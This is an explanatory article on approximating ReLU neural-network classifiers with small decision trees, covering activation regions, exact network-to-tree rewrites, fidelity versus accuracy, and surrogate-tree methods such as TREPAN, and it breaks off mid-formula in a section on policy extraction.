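# Approximating ReLU Classifiers with Small Decision Trees

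## What does it mean to approximate a ReLU classifier with a small tree?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a medical scan. Neural networks are often very accurate classifiers, but people find them hard to follow because a single answer can depend on millions of multiplications and additions that mean little individually. A decision tree is a simpler classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. Each result determines the next test, and the last result determines the class. Researchers have long tried to turn trained networks into rules or trees that people can read and that give the same or nearly the same answers. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first such method to 1988 and review 89 papers on the subject.

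### ReLU networks and their regions

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer computes one more weighted sum for each class as its score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the prediction.

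A network with two hidden units on the unit square, where both features x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, shows most of what matters:

score(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

At the input (0.9, 0.4), the first unit outputs 0.3 and the second outputs 0, so the score is 0.3 and the class is positive. At (0.2, 0.5), the outputs are 0 and 0.3, so the score is −0.3 and the class is negative. Both scores equal x1 + x2 − 1, and this formula holds on the whole square, so the network computes a linear function even though its two units are nonlinear.

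A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern records which hidden units are on, and an activation region is the set of inputs that share one pattern. In the example, only the first unit is on above the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, only the second is on below it, and both are off on the diagonal. Within a region, every unit either passes its sum along unchanged or contributes nothing, so the network reduces to a single linear function (strictly, an affine one, since it may include a constant). *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) writes this as a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the sums in each layer. The network is nonlinear only because the mask changes from region to region.

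Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that every activation region is convex and describe how the boundaries form. A unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, or a hyperplane when there are more than two features. The boundary of a unit in a later layer can bend, but only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. Hanin and Rolnick warn against confusing activation regions with linear regions, the pieces on which the network computes different linear functions. The two-unit network has two activation regions with area but only one linear region, because its units are mirror images of each other. For typical weights, the network computes different linear functions on most activation regions.

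For a tree, the boundary between the classes matters more than either kind of region. With two classes, the score is linear inside each activation region, so the class boundary either crosses that region in a straight line or misses it. If the output layer of the example subtracted a further 0.25, the class boundary would move to x1 + x2 = 1.25, inside the upper region, and the line where the units switch would no longer separate the classes. A tree that only has to reproduce the classes can ignore such lines, so a network with many regions might still have a small tree.

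### Axis-aligned, oblique and soft trees

Each internal node of a decision tree has a test, and each leaf has a class. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of models that combine networks and trees, describe the two usual kinds of test. Tests in an axis-aligned tree compare one feature with a threshold, as in x1 > 0.5, while tests in an oblique tree compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For the two-unit network, the oblique tree with the single test x1 + x2 > 1 matches the network on the whole square. An axis-aligned tree can only cut the square parallel to its sides, so it has to follow the diagonal in steps, and it needs more leaves for each further step.

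A soft decision tree replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made trees of this kind from trained networks. Each internal node has a weight vector w and a constant b, and each leaf has a probability for every class, as *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) explains. The node sends an input down one of its two branches with probability

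σ(β(w·x + b))

where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Take w = (1, 1) and b = −1, which mimics the diagonal. The input (0.6, 0.6) then takes that branch with probability 0.55 if β is 1 and 0.98 if β is 20. Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent, the usual method of training networks by many small corrections, can train the tree as well. A hard test offers no such slope to follow.

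A tree's size can be measured by its number of leaves, its depth or its average path length. A tree with L leaves and two branches at each test has L − 1 tests. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path from root to leaf. Average path length is the mean number of tests the tree makes to classify an input from a reference dataset, so it also depends on the data. These measures can rank trees differently. Suppose two trees each have eight leaves. If one is balanced, it has depth 3 and makes three tests on every input. If the other is a chain, it has depth 7, but it makes only about two tests on average if each test sends half of the remaining inputs to a leaf. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) preferred average path length because a count of nodes could penalize an accurate tree that needs long paths only for a few outliers.

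### Why the tree should be small

The usual argument for a small tree is that a person can carry out the whole computation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this simulatability, meaning that a person given the input and the model's parameters can "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction" in reasonable time. Wu and colleagues had doctors in mind. A doctor who can simulate a model can check its intermediate steps against medical knowledge, change an input slightly and follow the effect, and notice when a prediction rests on a bias in the data.

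Lipton argues that no class of model is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also points out that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work behind one prediction, and for trees these can differ widely. Anyone can trace one input through a tree with 1,000 leaves and depth 10, since that takes at most ten comparisons, but hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind. Researchers have not agreed on how small a tree must be to count as simulatable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, tie the readability of a tree to its depth and number of leaves, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps ordinary decision trees simulatable just by capping their depth.

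How simple a tree is also depends on the kind of test it uses. Lipton has a separate term, decomposability, for models whose every part has an intuitive meaning, such as a node that picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. An oblique test on an image of 28 by 28 pixels may involve 784 weights, so counting it as one test makes the tree look simpler than it is. To work out the exact output of a soft tree, a person has to go through every node, because each leaf contributes in proportion to the probability of reaching it.

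### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the tree and the network give the same class. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely.

Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of inputs in a two-class task, and a tree is wrong on 15%. The models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so how often they agree depends on how much their errors overlap.

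| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Only network wrong | Only tree wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| As expected if errors were independent | 1.5% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 78% |
| Complete | 10% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

In general, the rate of disagreement is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum. A tree with 95% fidelity to a network with 10% error therefore has an error between 5% and 15%, so it could be more accurate than the network it imitates. It could also copy the network's mistakes very closely. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) makes this point about simple models that imitate a complex one near a single input, and concludes that fidelity and accuracy need to be assessed separately. Accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who wants good predictions, but a tree with 15% error and 78% fidelity is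 a poor guide to what the network does, even if it predicts reasonably well.

Fidelity is also defined only for a given input distribution. Suppose the axis-aligned tree with the single test x1 > 0.5 approximates the two-unit network. If inputs are uniform over the square, the two disagree on two triangles, each with an area of one eighth, so fidelity is 75%. If the two features are always both above 0.5 or both below it, fidelity is 100%. If inputs are uniform over the other two quarters of the square, where one feature is above 0.5 and the other below, fidelity is 50%.

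Burger measured a similar effect. He picked 50 points where a small network gave two classes nearly equal probability and fitted a simple logistic model around each. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.1094 close to the chosen points and 0.0536 over the full neighbourhoods. An overall score is a weighted average over regions, so a large error in a small region may barely change it. Fidelity can also be misleading when it is measured on artificial inputs, because most of them may describe people who could not exist. When Burger added independent random noise to five numerical features of census records, 72.86% of the resulting inputs broke physical constraints, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative.

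### The target

The task now has an exact form. Given a network N, a distribution D over inputs, a budget of L leaves and a tolerance ε, find a tree T with at most L leaves such that

P[T(x) ≠ N(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

A tree approximates a ReLU classifier to within ε if its fidelity, the probability that the two agree on a random input, is at least 1 − ε. The smallest ε that a tree with L leaves can achieve depends on which tests the tree may use. On the two-unit network with uniform inputs and L = 2, the axis-aligned test x1 > 0.5 achieves ε = 0.25, and the oblique test x1 + x2 > 1 achieves ε = 0.

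Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, uses the same measure of error, the probability under D that two models differ. His algorithm receives samples from D and the full network, including its weights, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm sees only labelled samples. He does not expect every network to have a useful simple counterpart, so a suitable tree may not exist for a given L and ε. Vidal and Ferry minimize a single objective, the disagreement plus a constant times a complexity penalty. A larger constant favours simpler trees but allows more disagreement.

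### Routes from a network to a tree

An exact rewrite is a tree that gives the same output as the network on every input it covers, but its drawback is its size. This is stricter than ε = 0, which allows disagreement on inputs that have probability zero under D. A surrogate tree is fitted to imitate a trained network, with some disagreement allowed. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built such trees with TREPAN, an algorithm that queries the network. A third approach builds the tree on learned features, the values that the network's hidden units compute, instead of on the raw input. Tree regularization, which Wu and colleagues introduced, changes the network itself by adding to the training loss a penalty on the size of the tree needed to imitate the network.

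Much of this work calls the network the teacher and the model trained to imitate it the student. Distillation means training the student on the teacher's outputs, often its class probabilities, instead of on the true labels alone. Probabilities hold more information than class labels. As Burger notes, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the same label, which hides a large difference in the network's confidence.

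*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies extraction methods by how much of the network they use. The classification applies to trees because each path from root to leaf is a rule that assigns a class when every test on the path has a given outcome. Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box and derives rules only from its inputs and outputs. Decompositional extraction derives rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights, then combines them into rules for the whole network. Eclectic extraction combines the two approaches.

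On the two-unit network, a pedagogical method would sample points from the square, record the class the network assigns to each, and fit a tree to the results without using the hidden units. TREPAN is a pedagogical method. A decompositional method would use the weights to determine that one unit is on when x1 + x2 > 1 and the other when x1 + x2 < 1, then work out the class for each case. The exact rewrite in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) is decompositional because it builds its rules layer by layer from the on and off states of the hidden units.

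The 1995 survey also set out four criteria for extracted rules, which Diederich (2008) restates in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, which for a tree means the number of leaves and the lengths of the paths to them. Consistency requires that rules extracted after different training runs of the network classify new examples the same way. Portability, a separate dimension, concerns how far a method depends on a particular architecture or training procedure. Tree regularization is not portable in this sense, because it cannot be applied to a finished network without retraining it.

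## Why not rewrite the network exactly as a tree?

Every finite ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree using a short procedure. If the resulting tree were small enough to read, nobody would need an approximation. The difficulty is the tree's size and the form of its tests.

### The construction step by step

The tree tests the hidden units one at a time, in the order the network computes them. Each node checks whether one unit's weighted sum is positive. For a first-layer unit, that sum is a linear function of the input, so the node uses the unit's own weights and constant. A second-layer unit takes its inputs from the first layer. The earlier tests on the path determine which first-layer units are on, so along that path the second-layer sum is also a linear function of the original input.

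Once a path has tested every hidden unit, it has fixed the activation pattern, and the remaining weights multiply out. With two hidden layers, the network computes

score(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

where each W is a layer's weight matrix and each b holds its constants. D1 and D2 are the masks of ones and zeros, written as diagonal matrices. With the masks fixed, the whole expression reduces to Ax + c, where A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1. The leaf stores A and c. For two classes, one last test checks whether Ax + c is positive. With more classes, a few further tests compare the scores in pairs.

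*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) works through a network with two inputs and three hidden units. At the input (0.5, −0.5), the hidden units' sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third unit is on. Its sum is x1 − 0.1x2 + 1.2. The output unit multiplies this by 1.2 and adds 1.4, so the tree's leaf for this input computes 1.2x1 − 0.12x2 + 2.84. Both the leaf and the network return 3.5. Orfanos and Lelis prove by induction over the layers that the tree and the network give the same output on every input.

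On the two-unit network, whose score is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the root tests x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 and both of its children test 1 − x1 − x2 > 0. That makes four paths:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that take this path | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | None | – | – |
| On | Off | Above the diagonal | x1 + x2 − 1 | Positive |
| Off | On | Below the diagonal | x1 + x2 − 1 | Negative |
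| Off | Off | On the diagonal | 0 | Negative, if a score of 0 counts as negative |

No input can turn both units on, so that branch can be removed. When the first unit is off, both remaining leaves give the same class, so the second test can be removed too. This leaves a single oblique test, x1 + x2 > 1.

### How fast the tree grows

Larger networks rarely simplify this much. A network with n hidden units gives a tree of depth n, plus the final tests for the class. If both answers stay possible at every node, the number of paths doubles with each unit and reaches 2^n. Ten units give 1,024 paths, and 100 units give about 1.3 × 10^30. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee use the same relation in the opposite direction, with M units implicitly representing an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. M units are enough because the leaves share the units' weights. Writing the tree out loses this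 sharing, since every leaf then needs its own linear function.

Many of these paths are geometrically impossible. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches along a line, so 100 units cut the plane with 100 lines. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k segments. Each segment splits one existing piece of the plane in two, so the k-th line adds at most k pieces. The total is therefore at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 pieces. A tree without impossible branches has one path for each piece, so this is also the maximum number of paths, compared with 2^100 before.

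For N units and d inputs, the bound is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N, k) for k from 0 to d. For 100 units, it is 5,051 with two inputs and about 7 × 10^20 with 20 inputs. With 100 or more inputs, as with an image of 784 pixels, it is 2^100, the number of possible on/off patterns. Adding layers also raises the bound. Inside each region of the first layer, the second-layer units again switch along straight lines, so the bounds for the layers multiply. Two layers of 100 units on two inputs allow up to 5,051², or about 25.5 million, regions.

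Chang, Dahlin and colleagues use this count in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (2023) to prove that their trees grow only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers if the numbers of inputs, layers and outputs are fixed. Their algorithm never creates an impossible branch, because it splits a node only after checking that some inputs reaching the node turn the unit on and others turn it off. All the tests on the path are linear, so each check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

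The resulting tree is exact but need not be the smallest such tree, because the construction splits wherever a unit can switch, even if the class doesn't change there. In the example that Chang and colleagues use, a network with one hidden unit chooses among three actions. The tree first tests x1 > 0, where the unit switches, and then x1 > 0.001, where the chosen action changes. Two of its three leaves give the same action, so the second test alone would be enough.

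### Exact trees in practice

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* introduced the exact-convertible decision tree (EC-DT) algorithm, which turns each path into a rule and discards rules with contradictory conditions. The networks tested had two hidden layers of five units each, so at most 1,024 activation patterns were possible. The exact trees matched the networks with 100% fidelity. They averaged between 10 and 110 rules across 18 classification datasets, and two networks that steered a simulated sheepdog needed 232 and 282 rules.

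The same experiments also compared exact trees with ordinary axis-aligned ones. On data about whether a room is occupied, the axis-aligned tree had 99.95% fidelity with an average of 2.5 rules and about one condition per rule, while the exact tree had 13.5 rules with 11 conditions each. For the sheepdog, the exact trees were smaller. The axis-aligned trees had 791 and 1,098 rules and still disagreed with the networks on about 6% and 7% of inputs. An exact tree can be several times larger or several times smaller than an axis-aligned one, depending on how well axis-aligned cuts fit the class boundary.

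Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, stated the equivalence for any activation function and extended it to convolutional networks and to networks with skip connections and normalization. He also found some computational advantages for small networks. However, a finite tree of the kind described here can only approximate a network that uses a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, in its hidden layers, because the tree needs a branch for each linear piece of the function and a smooth curve has no linear pieces.

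An exact tree can be useful even if no person reads it. Chang and colleagues converted controllers into trees. A controller is a network that chooses an action based on the current state of a system. They kept the network to run the system and used the tree to verify the controller, which means proving that it always reaches its goal. They call their trees soft, but each node sends an input entirely to one side, so these are ordinary oblique trees. The controllers either drove an underpowered car out of a valley, using two inputs, or balanced a pole on a cart, using four. The algorithm converted each one in under 60 seconds. One car controller had two hidden layers of 32 units, which gives 2^64 conceivable patterns but at most 529², or 279,841, regions.

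Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. A solver working on the network needs extra variables for the hidden units, whereas the tree relates the input directly to the action. Even with the tree, for a car controller with a single hidden unit, the solver could check a whole run at once within 60,000 seconds only up to 64 time steps, compared with 38 for the network.

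Orfanos and Lelis wanted people to be able to read their trees. An oblique tree is also a program made of nested if-then-else statements, so they trained small networks to control simulated machines and translated them into programs. Their clearest example is a network with one hidden unit that drives the car out of the valley. After they dropped the terms that had little effect, the program accelerated left if the car was moving left and accelerated right otherwise. This version is easy to remember, but it only approximates the network. It scored 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the exact program, and a score of 90 counts as solving the task.

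A network with 32 hidden units has about 4.3 billion possible activation patterns, but the networks Orfanos and Lelis studied used only about 190 to 5,000 across 100 runs of each task. Orfanos and Lelis removed the branches that the runs never reached, and they describe the resulting trees as approximations too.

### What RENTT's exactness covers

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), an algorithm that runs the training data through the network, records which activation patterns occur and creates only the nodes that at least one sample passes through. A dataset of 1,000 samples can produce at most 1,000 patterns, however many units the network has, so the tree no longer doubles in size with each added unit.

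The published sizes show how much is left after the various kinds of pruning. They count different things, so they are comparable only roughly.

| Source | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Size after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, 18 datasets | 5 + 5 | 1,024 | 10 to 110 rules on average |
| *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, sheepdog | 5 + 5 | 1,024 | 232 and 282 rules on average |
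| Orfanos and Lelis, control tasks | 32 | 4.3 billion | About 190 to 5,000 patterns |
| Monke and colleagues, eight small tasks | 8 + 4 | 4,096 | 39 to 398 nodes |
| Monke and colleagues, forest cover | 64 + 32 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 7,638,684 nodes |

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small classification datasets while increasing the number of hidden units, n. RENTT's runtime grew roughly as n^1.3 to n^1.5 and its memory use as n^1.7 to n^1.9. EC-DT's runtime grew roughly as n^19 and its memory use as n^8.7. Extrapolating the fitted trends to 10,000 hidden units gives 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for RENTT, and about 6 × 10^49 years for EC-DT. The EC-DT estimate has little practical meaning because the algorithm exhausted the test machine's 96 gigabytes of memory on far smaller networks. Much of RENTT's speed comes from covering only the patterns in its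 data, whereas EC-DT is designed to cover every possible input.

The tree is exact only for inputs whose activation pattern was recorded when it was built. On the training and test data that Monke and colleagues used to build the trees, network and tree gave the same outputs up to rounding error. Any new input with a recorded pattern also gets exactly the network's output, because the leaf holds the correct linear function for the whole region. An input with an unrecorded pattern reaches a missing branch, so the tree gives no output. If every training sample for the two-unit network lay above the diagonal, RENTT would build only the path for that side, and the tree would give no output for the point (0.2, 0.5).

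Monke and colleagues point out that the missing branch can be added when such an input turns up. The program works out the new activation pattern from the network's weights, multiplies out the matching linear function and attaches the path to the tree. The original network therefore has to stay in memory while the tree is in use, and it, or an equivalent calculation, has to handle inputs for which someone might have wanted the tree. Chang and colleagues instead remove only branches that no input can reach. Their method covers every input, but Monke and colleagues expect it to need significantly more time and memory.

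### Why an exact tree can still be unreadable

Besides being large, an exact tree can have complicated rules. The rules from EC-DT had 9 to 11 conditions each on the classification datasets, roughly one for every hidden unit, and each condition can involve all the features. Training can help by pushing many of the network's weights to zero. Orfanos and Lelis note that this works well with a single hidden layer, because the tree's conditions then use the network's weights directly. Conditions for later layers combine the weights of several earlier units, so a feature drops out only if all its contributions are zero or cancel.

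An exact tree also preserves unnecessary detail. Monke and colleagues trained one network to compute the absolute value |x| and another to compute a linear function of three features. A tree with linear functions at its leaves needs one test for |x| and none for the linear function, but RENTT's trees had 39 and 48 nodes. Some of these nodes send all their samples down the same branch, but RENTT keeps them anyway. Since both networks fitted their functions almost perfectly, any other unnecessary splits separate regions where the network computes nearly the same thing. On the forest data, with 581,012 records, the tree had about 13 nodes per record.

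Monke and colleagues themselves call the trees "too complex to understand" and summarize them with feature importances, which measure how much each feature matters to an output. A feature's effect is its weight in the leaf's linear function, and its contribution is that weight times the feature's value. On the two-unit network at (0.9, 0.4), the score is x1 + x2 − 1. Both features have an effect of 1, and their contributions of 0.9 and 0.4 plus the constant −1 give the score of 0.3. This explanation is exact, but it uses a single leaf, so anyone with the network's weights could calculate it without building the rest of the tree.

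A summary of the whole network has to combine the leaves, which loses information. To measure a feature's overall effect, Monke and colleagues average its weight over all the recorded regions, counting each region equally however many samples it holds. If a network computes |x| with one region on each side of zero, the weights of x are −1 and 1, which average to 0 even though x alone determines the output.

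## How is a tree fitted to a trained network's answers?

An exact rewrite takes its tests from the network's hidden units, so its size grows with their number. A surrogate tree avoids this because it is fitted only to the network's answers. The simplest way to build one is to run an ordinary tree-learning program, such as CART or C4.5, on inputs labelled with those answers. These programs are greedy, meaning they choose the test that best separates the classes at the root, split the data, and repeat this on each part without revising earlier tests.

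The data soon runs short as the tree gets deeper. If 1,000 examples split evenly at every test, a node five levels down has about 31 examples from which to choose its own test. Getting more patient records requires more patients, but a trained network can label made-up inputs with little computation, so the difficulty is in choosing which inputs to make up.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to use this supply of labels. The algorithm first relabels the training examples with the network's answers. At each node, it adds made-up inputs to the training examples that reach the node until it has enough (at least 1,000 in their experiments). Each made-up input must satisfy every test on the path to the node. Within those constraints, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data.

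TREPAN uses m-of-n tests, which pass when at least m of n listed conditions are true. For example, a tree that checks one symptom at a time needs five nodes to express the single test "at least two of fever, cough and fatigue". To find a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It scores each candidate by its gain ratio. The gain is the reduction in entropy from splitting the inputs. Entropy measures uncertainty about the class, and is 1 bit for an even mix of two classes and 0 when all inputs have the same class. The gain ratio divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is highest when the two branches receive equal shares of the inputs.

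Ordinary programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs that end up at this node with the wrong answer. Added up over all the leaves, these products give the tree's total disagreement with the network, so TREPAN always works on the leaf that contributes most to it. This order matters because the user can cap the number of nodes. A node also stops growing once TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of its inputs belong to one class.

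### One split by hand

The two-unit network from earlier gives the positive class above the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1 of the unit square. Suppose that inputs are uniform over the square and that TREPAN may use only the conditions x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5. The root then has these candidates, apart from x2 > 0.5 alone, which scores the same as x1 > 0.5:

| Test | Inputs that pass | Positive among those | Positive among the rest | Gain ratio |
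|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.19 |
| At least one condition | 75% | 67% | 0% | 0.38 |
| Both conditions | 25% | 100% | 33% | 0.38 |

Before the split, the two classes are equally common, so the entropy is 1 bit. The test x1 > 0.5 divides the inputs into two halves, each with an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the gain is 0.19. The split itself has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain ratio is also 0.19. When the test requires both conditions, the quarter of inputs that pass has an entropy of 0 and the other three quarters have an entropy of 0.92. The gain is 1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31, and dividing it by the split's entropy of 0.81 gives a gain ratio of 0.38.

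The two-condition tests tie, so suppose TREPAN requires both conditions. All inputs that pass are positive, and 59 positive answers in a row would be enough to close that leaf, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The other leaf predicts the negative class. Its reach is 0.75 and its fidelity is two thirds, so its reach times one minus its fidelity is 0.25, and TREPAN expands it next.

At this point the tree agrees with the network on 75% of inputs, the same as it would have with the test x1 > 0.5. But after the m-of-n test, a quarter of the square needs no further splits, whereas after x1 > 0.5 both leaves would still need splitting.

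### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene), finding the protein-coding parts of DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They limited each tree to 15 internal nodes. For comparison, they trained C4.5 on the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, TREPAN |
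|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, but a node with an m-of-n test takes longer to read. When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition separately, TREPAN's trees had 20.8 to 36 conditions. TREPAN used far fewer conditions than C4.5's 155 on protein coding, about as many as C4.5 on heart disease and voting, and twice as many on promoters.

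The promoter result is weaker than it looks, because two classifiers with accuracies of 90.6% and 87.6% would agree on about 80% of inputs even if their errors were independent. The tree's fidelity of 85.7% therefore comes more from learning the task than from learning this particular network. On the voting data, independent errors would give about 84% agreement, but the tree reached 95.9%. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. TREPAN would run the same way on a deep ReLU network, but we can't predict its fidelity there from these results.

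Much of the later work simplified the tests. In their survey of neural trees, Li, Song and colleagues describe several successors to TREPAN that replaced m-of-n tests with single-feature ones. For instance, Dancey and colleagues kept TREPAN's sampling but grew a CART tree from the samples.

### Better samples, and a limit theorem

TREPAN draws each feature independently, which can produce inputs that never occur in the real data. Suppose the real data for the two-unit network lies only in the two quarters of the square where both features are above 0.5 or both are below it. Each feature on its own is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, so half of the inputs TREPAN generates at the root fall in the two empty quarters.

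Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted set of bell-shaped clusters, to the training data. Two clusters would be enough to keep most samples in the occupied quarters. Their trees are axis-aligned, so the tests on the path to a node confine each feature to an interval, and the node covers a box. Their algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies inside the box, picks a cluster in proportion to that amount, and draws a point from the part inside. An earlier method by Breiman and Shang drew points from the whole distribution and discarded those that didn't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, getting 1,000 samples this way takes about a million draws.

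The algorithm chooses tests by Gini impurity, which for a node is

(1 − the sum of the squared class shares) × the probability of reaching the node

On the two-unit network with uniform inputs, the root has an impurity of 0.5. The test x1 > 0.5 leaves 0.1875 on each side, so it removes 0.125. With unlimited samples, the algorithm would compute these quantities exactly and build what Bastani and colleagues call the exact greedy tree. They prove that the extracted tree converges to it. For any ε and δ, some number of samples per node is enough for the two trees to agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ.

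The theorem shows that enough samples remove one source of error, the shortage of data deep in the tree, but it gives no number for how many are enough. Even the exact greedy tree may imitate the network badly, since greedy splitting can fail on some functions however much data it has. The proof also assumes that each node has a single best test. The two-unit network breaks this assumption at the root, where x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 reduce impurity equally, so different samples will lead to different trees.

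The extracted trees had higher fidelity than CART trees on every problem in the experiments, usually by a small margin. Three of the problems used a neural network classifier as the teacher. For these, Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The extracted trees scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 for breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 for skin disease, and 0.842 against 0.820 for prostate cancer.

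Bastani and colleagues' main case study used a random forest, a vote among many trees, that predicted diabetes risk from medical records. The extracted tree had 31 nodes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it rated those with unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low-risk. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them on prevention. The pattern appeared in both the data and the forest. Bastani and colleagues warn that acting on the forest's predictions would mean ending preventive care for the patients it rated low-risk, many of whom particularly need it. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so the case is better evidence that an extracted tree can reveal faults than that it can explain a good model.

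### Extraction without training data

A hospital or bank may release a network but not its training records, which leaves no data for estimating the input distribution. A tree fitted on random inputs instead can match the network poorly on real data. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict whether credit card clients would default, then fitted a CART tree to its answers on random inputs. The tree had a fidelity of 82.7% on those inputs but 25.3% on the real clients. Its first test was whether a past payment was larger than 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 clients.

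Marton and colleagues' alternative needs no input data when it is applied. A second network, the I-Net, reads the trained network's weights and outputs a tree. For each internal node, the I-Net gives a score and a threshold for every feature, and the tree splits on the highest-scoring feature at its threshold. For each leaf, it gives a class probability. To train the I-Net, they generated many artificial datasets, drawing each feature from one of five families of distributions, and trained a small network on each dataset. They then adjusted the I-Net so that its trees matched each network's answers on that network's training data.

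On eight real datasets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%. CART trees fitted to random inputs averaged 73.2%, 72.8% or 59.7%, depending on how the inputs were drawn. The I-Net did best on six of the eight.

The credit example is less favourable to the I-Net than these averages suggest. The I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 75.8% on the real clients, compared with 25.3% for the failed CART tree. The CART tree predicted "default" for all but 7 clients, so the network must have predicted "default" for about a quarter of them. A tree with no tests that always predicted "no default" would therefore have had a fidelity of about 74.7%, so the I-Net recovered very little of what the network had learned. Each network architecture also needs its own I-Net, because an I-Net takes a list of weights of fixed length.

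### When the tree determines its own inputs

A controller with a fixed set of actions is a classifier whose inputs are states. When a tree replaces a network as the controller, a mistake can put the system in a state that never occurs under the network's control. The tree had no training examples there, so it is likely to make further mistakes. The distribution D on which fidelity matters therefore depends on the tree itself.

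An older algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by repetition. It runs the network, records the states and the network's actions, and fits a first tree. It then runs the tree, labels the states that the tree reaches with the actions the network would have chosen, adds them to the data and fits a new tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, kept this loop and added a weight for each state s:

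weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

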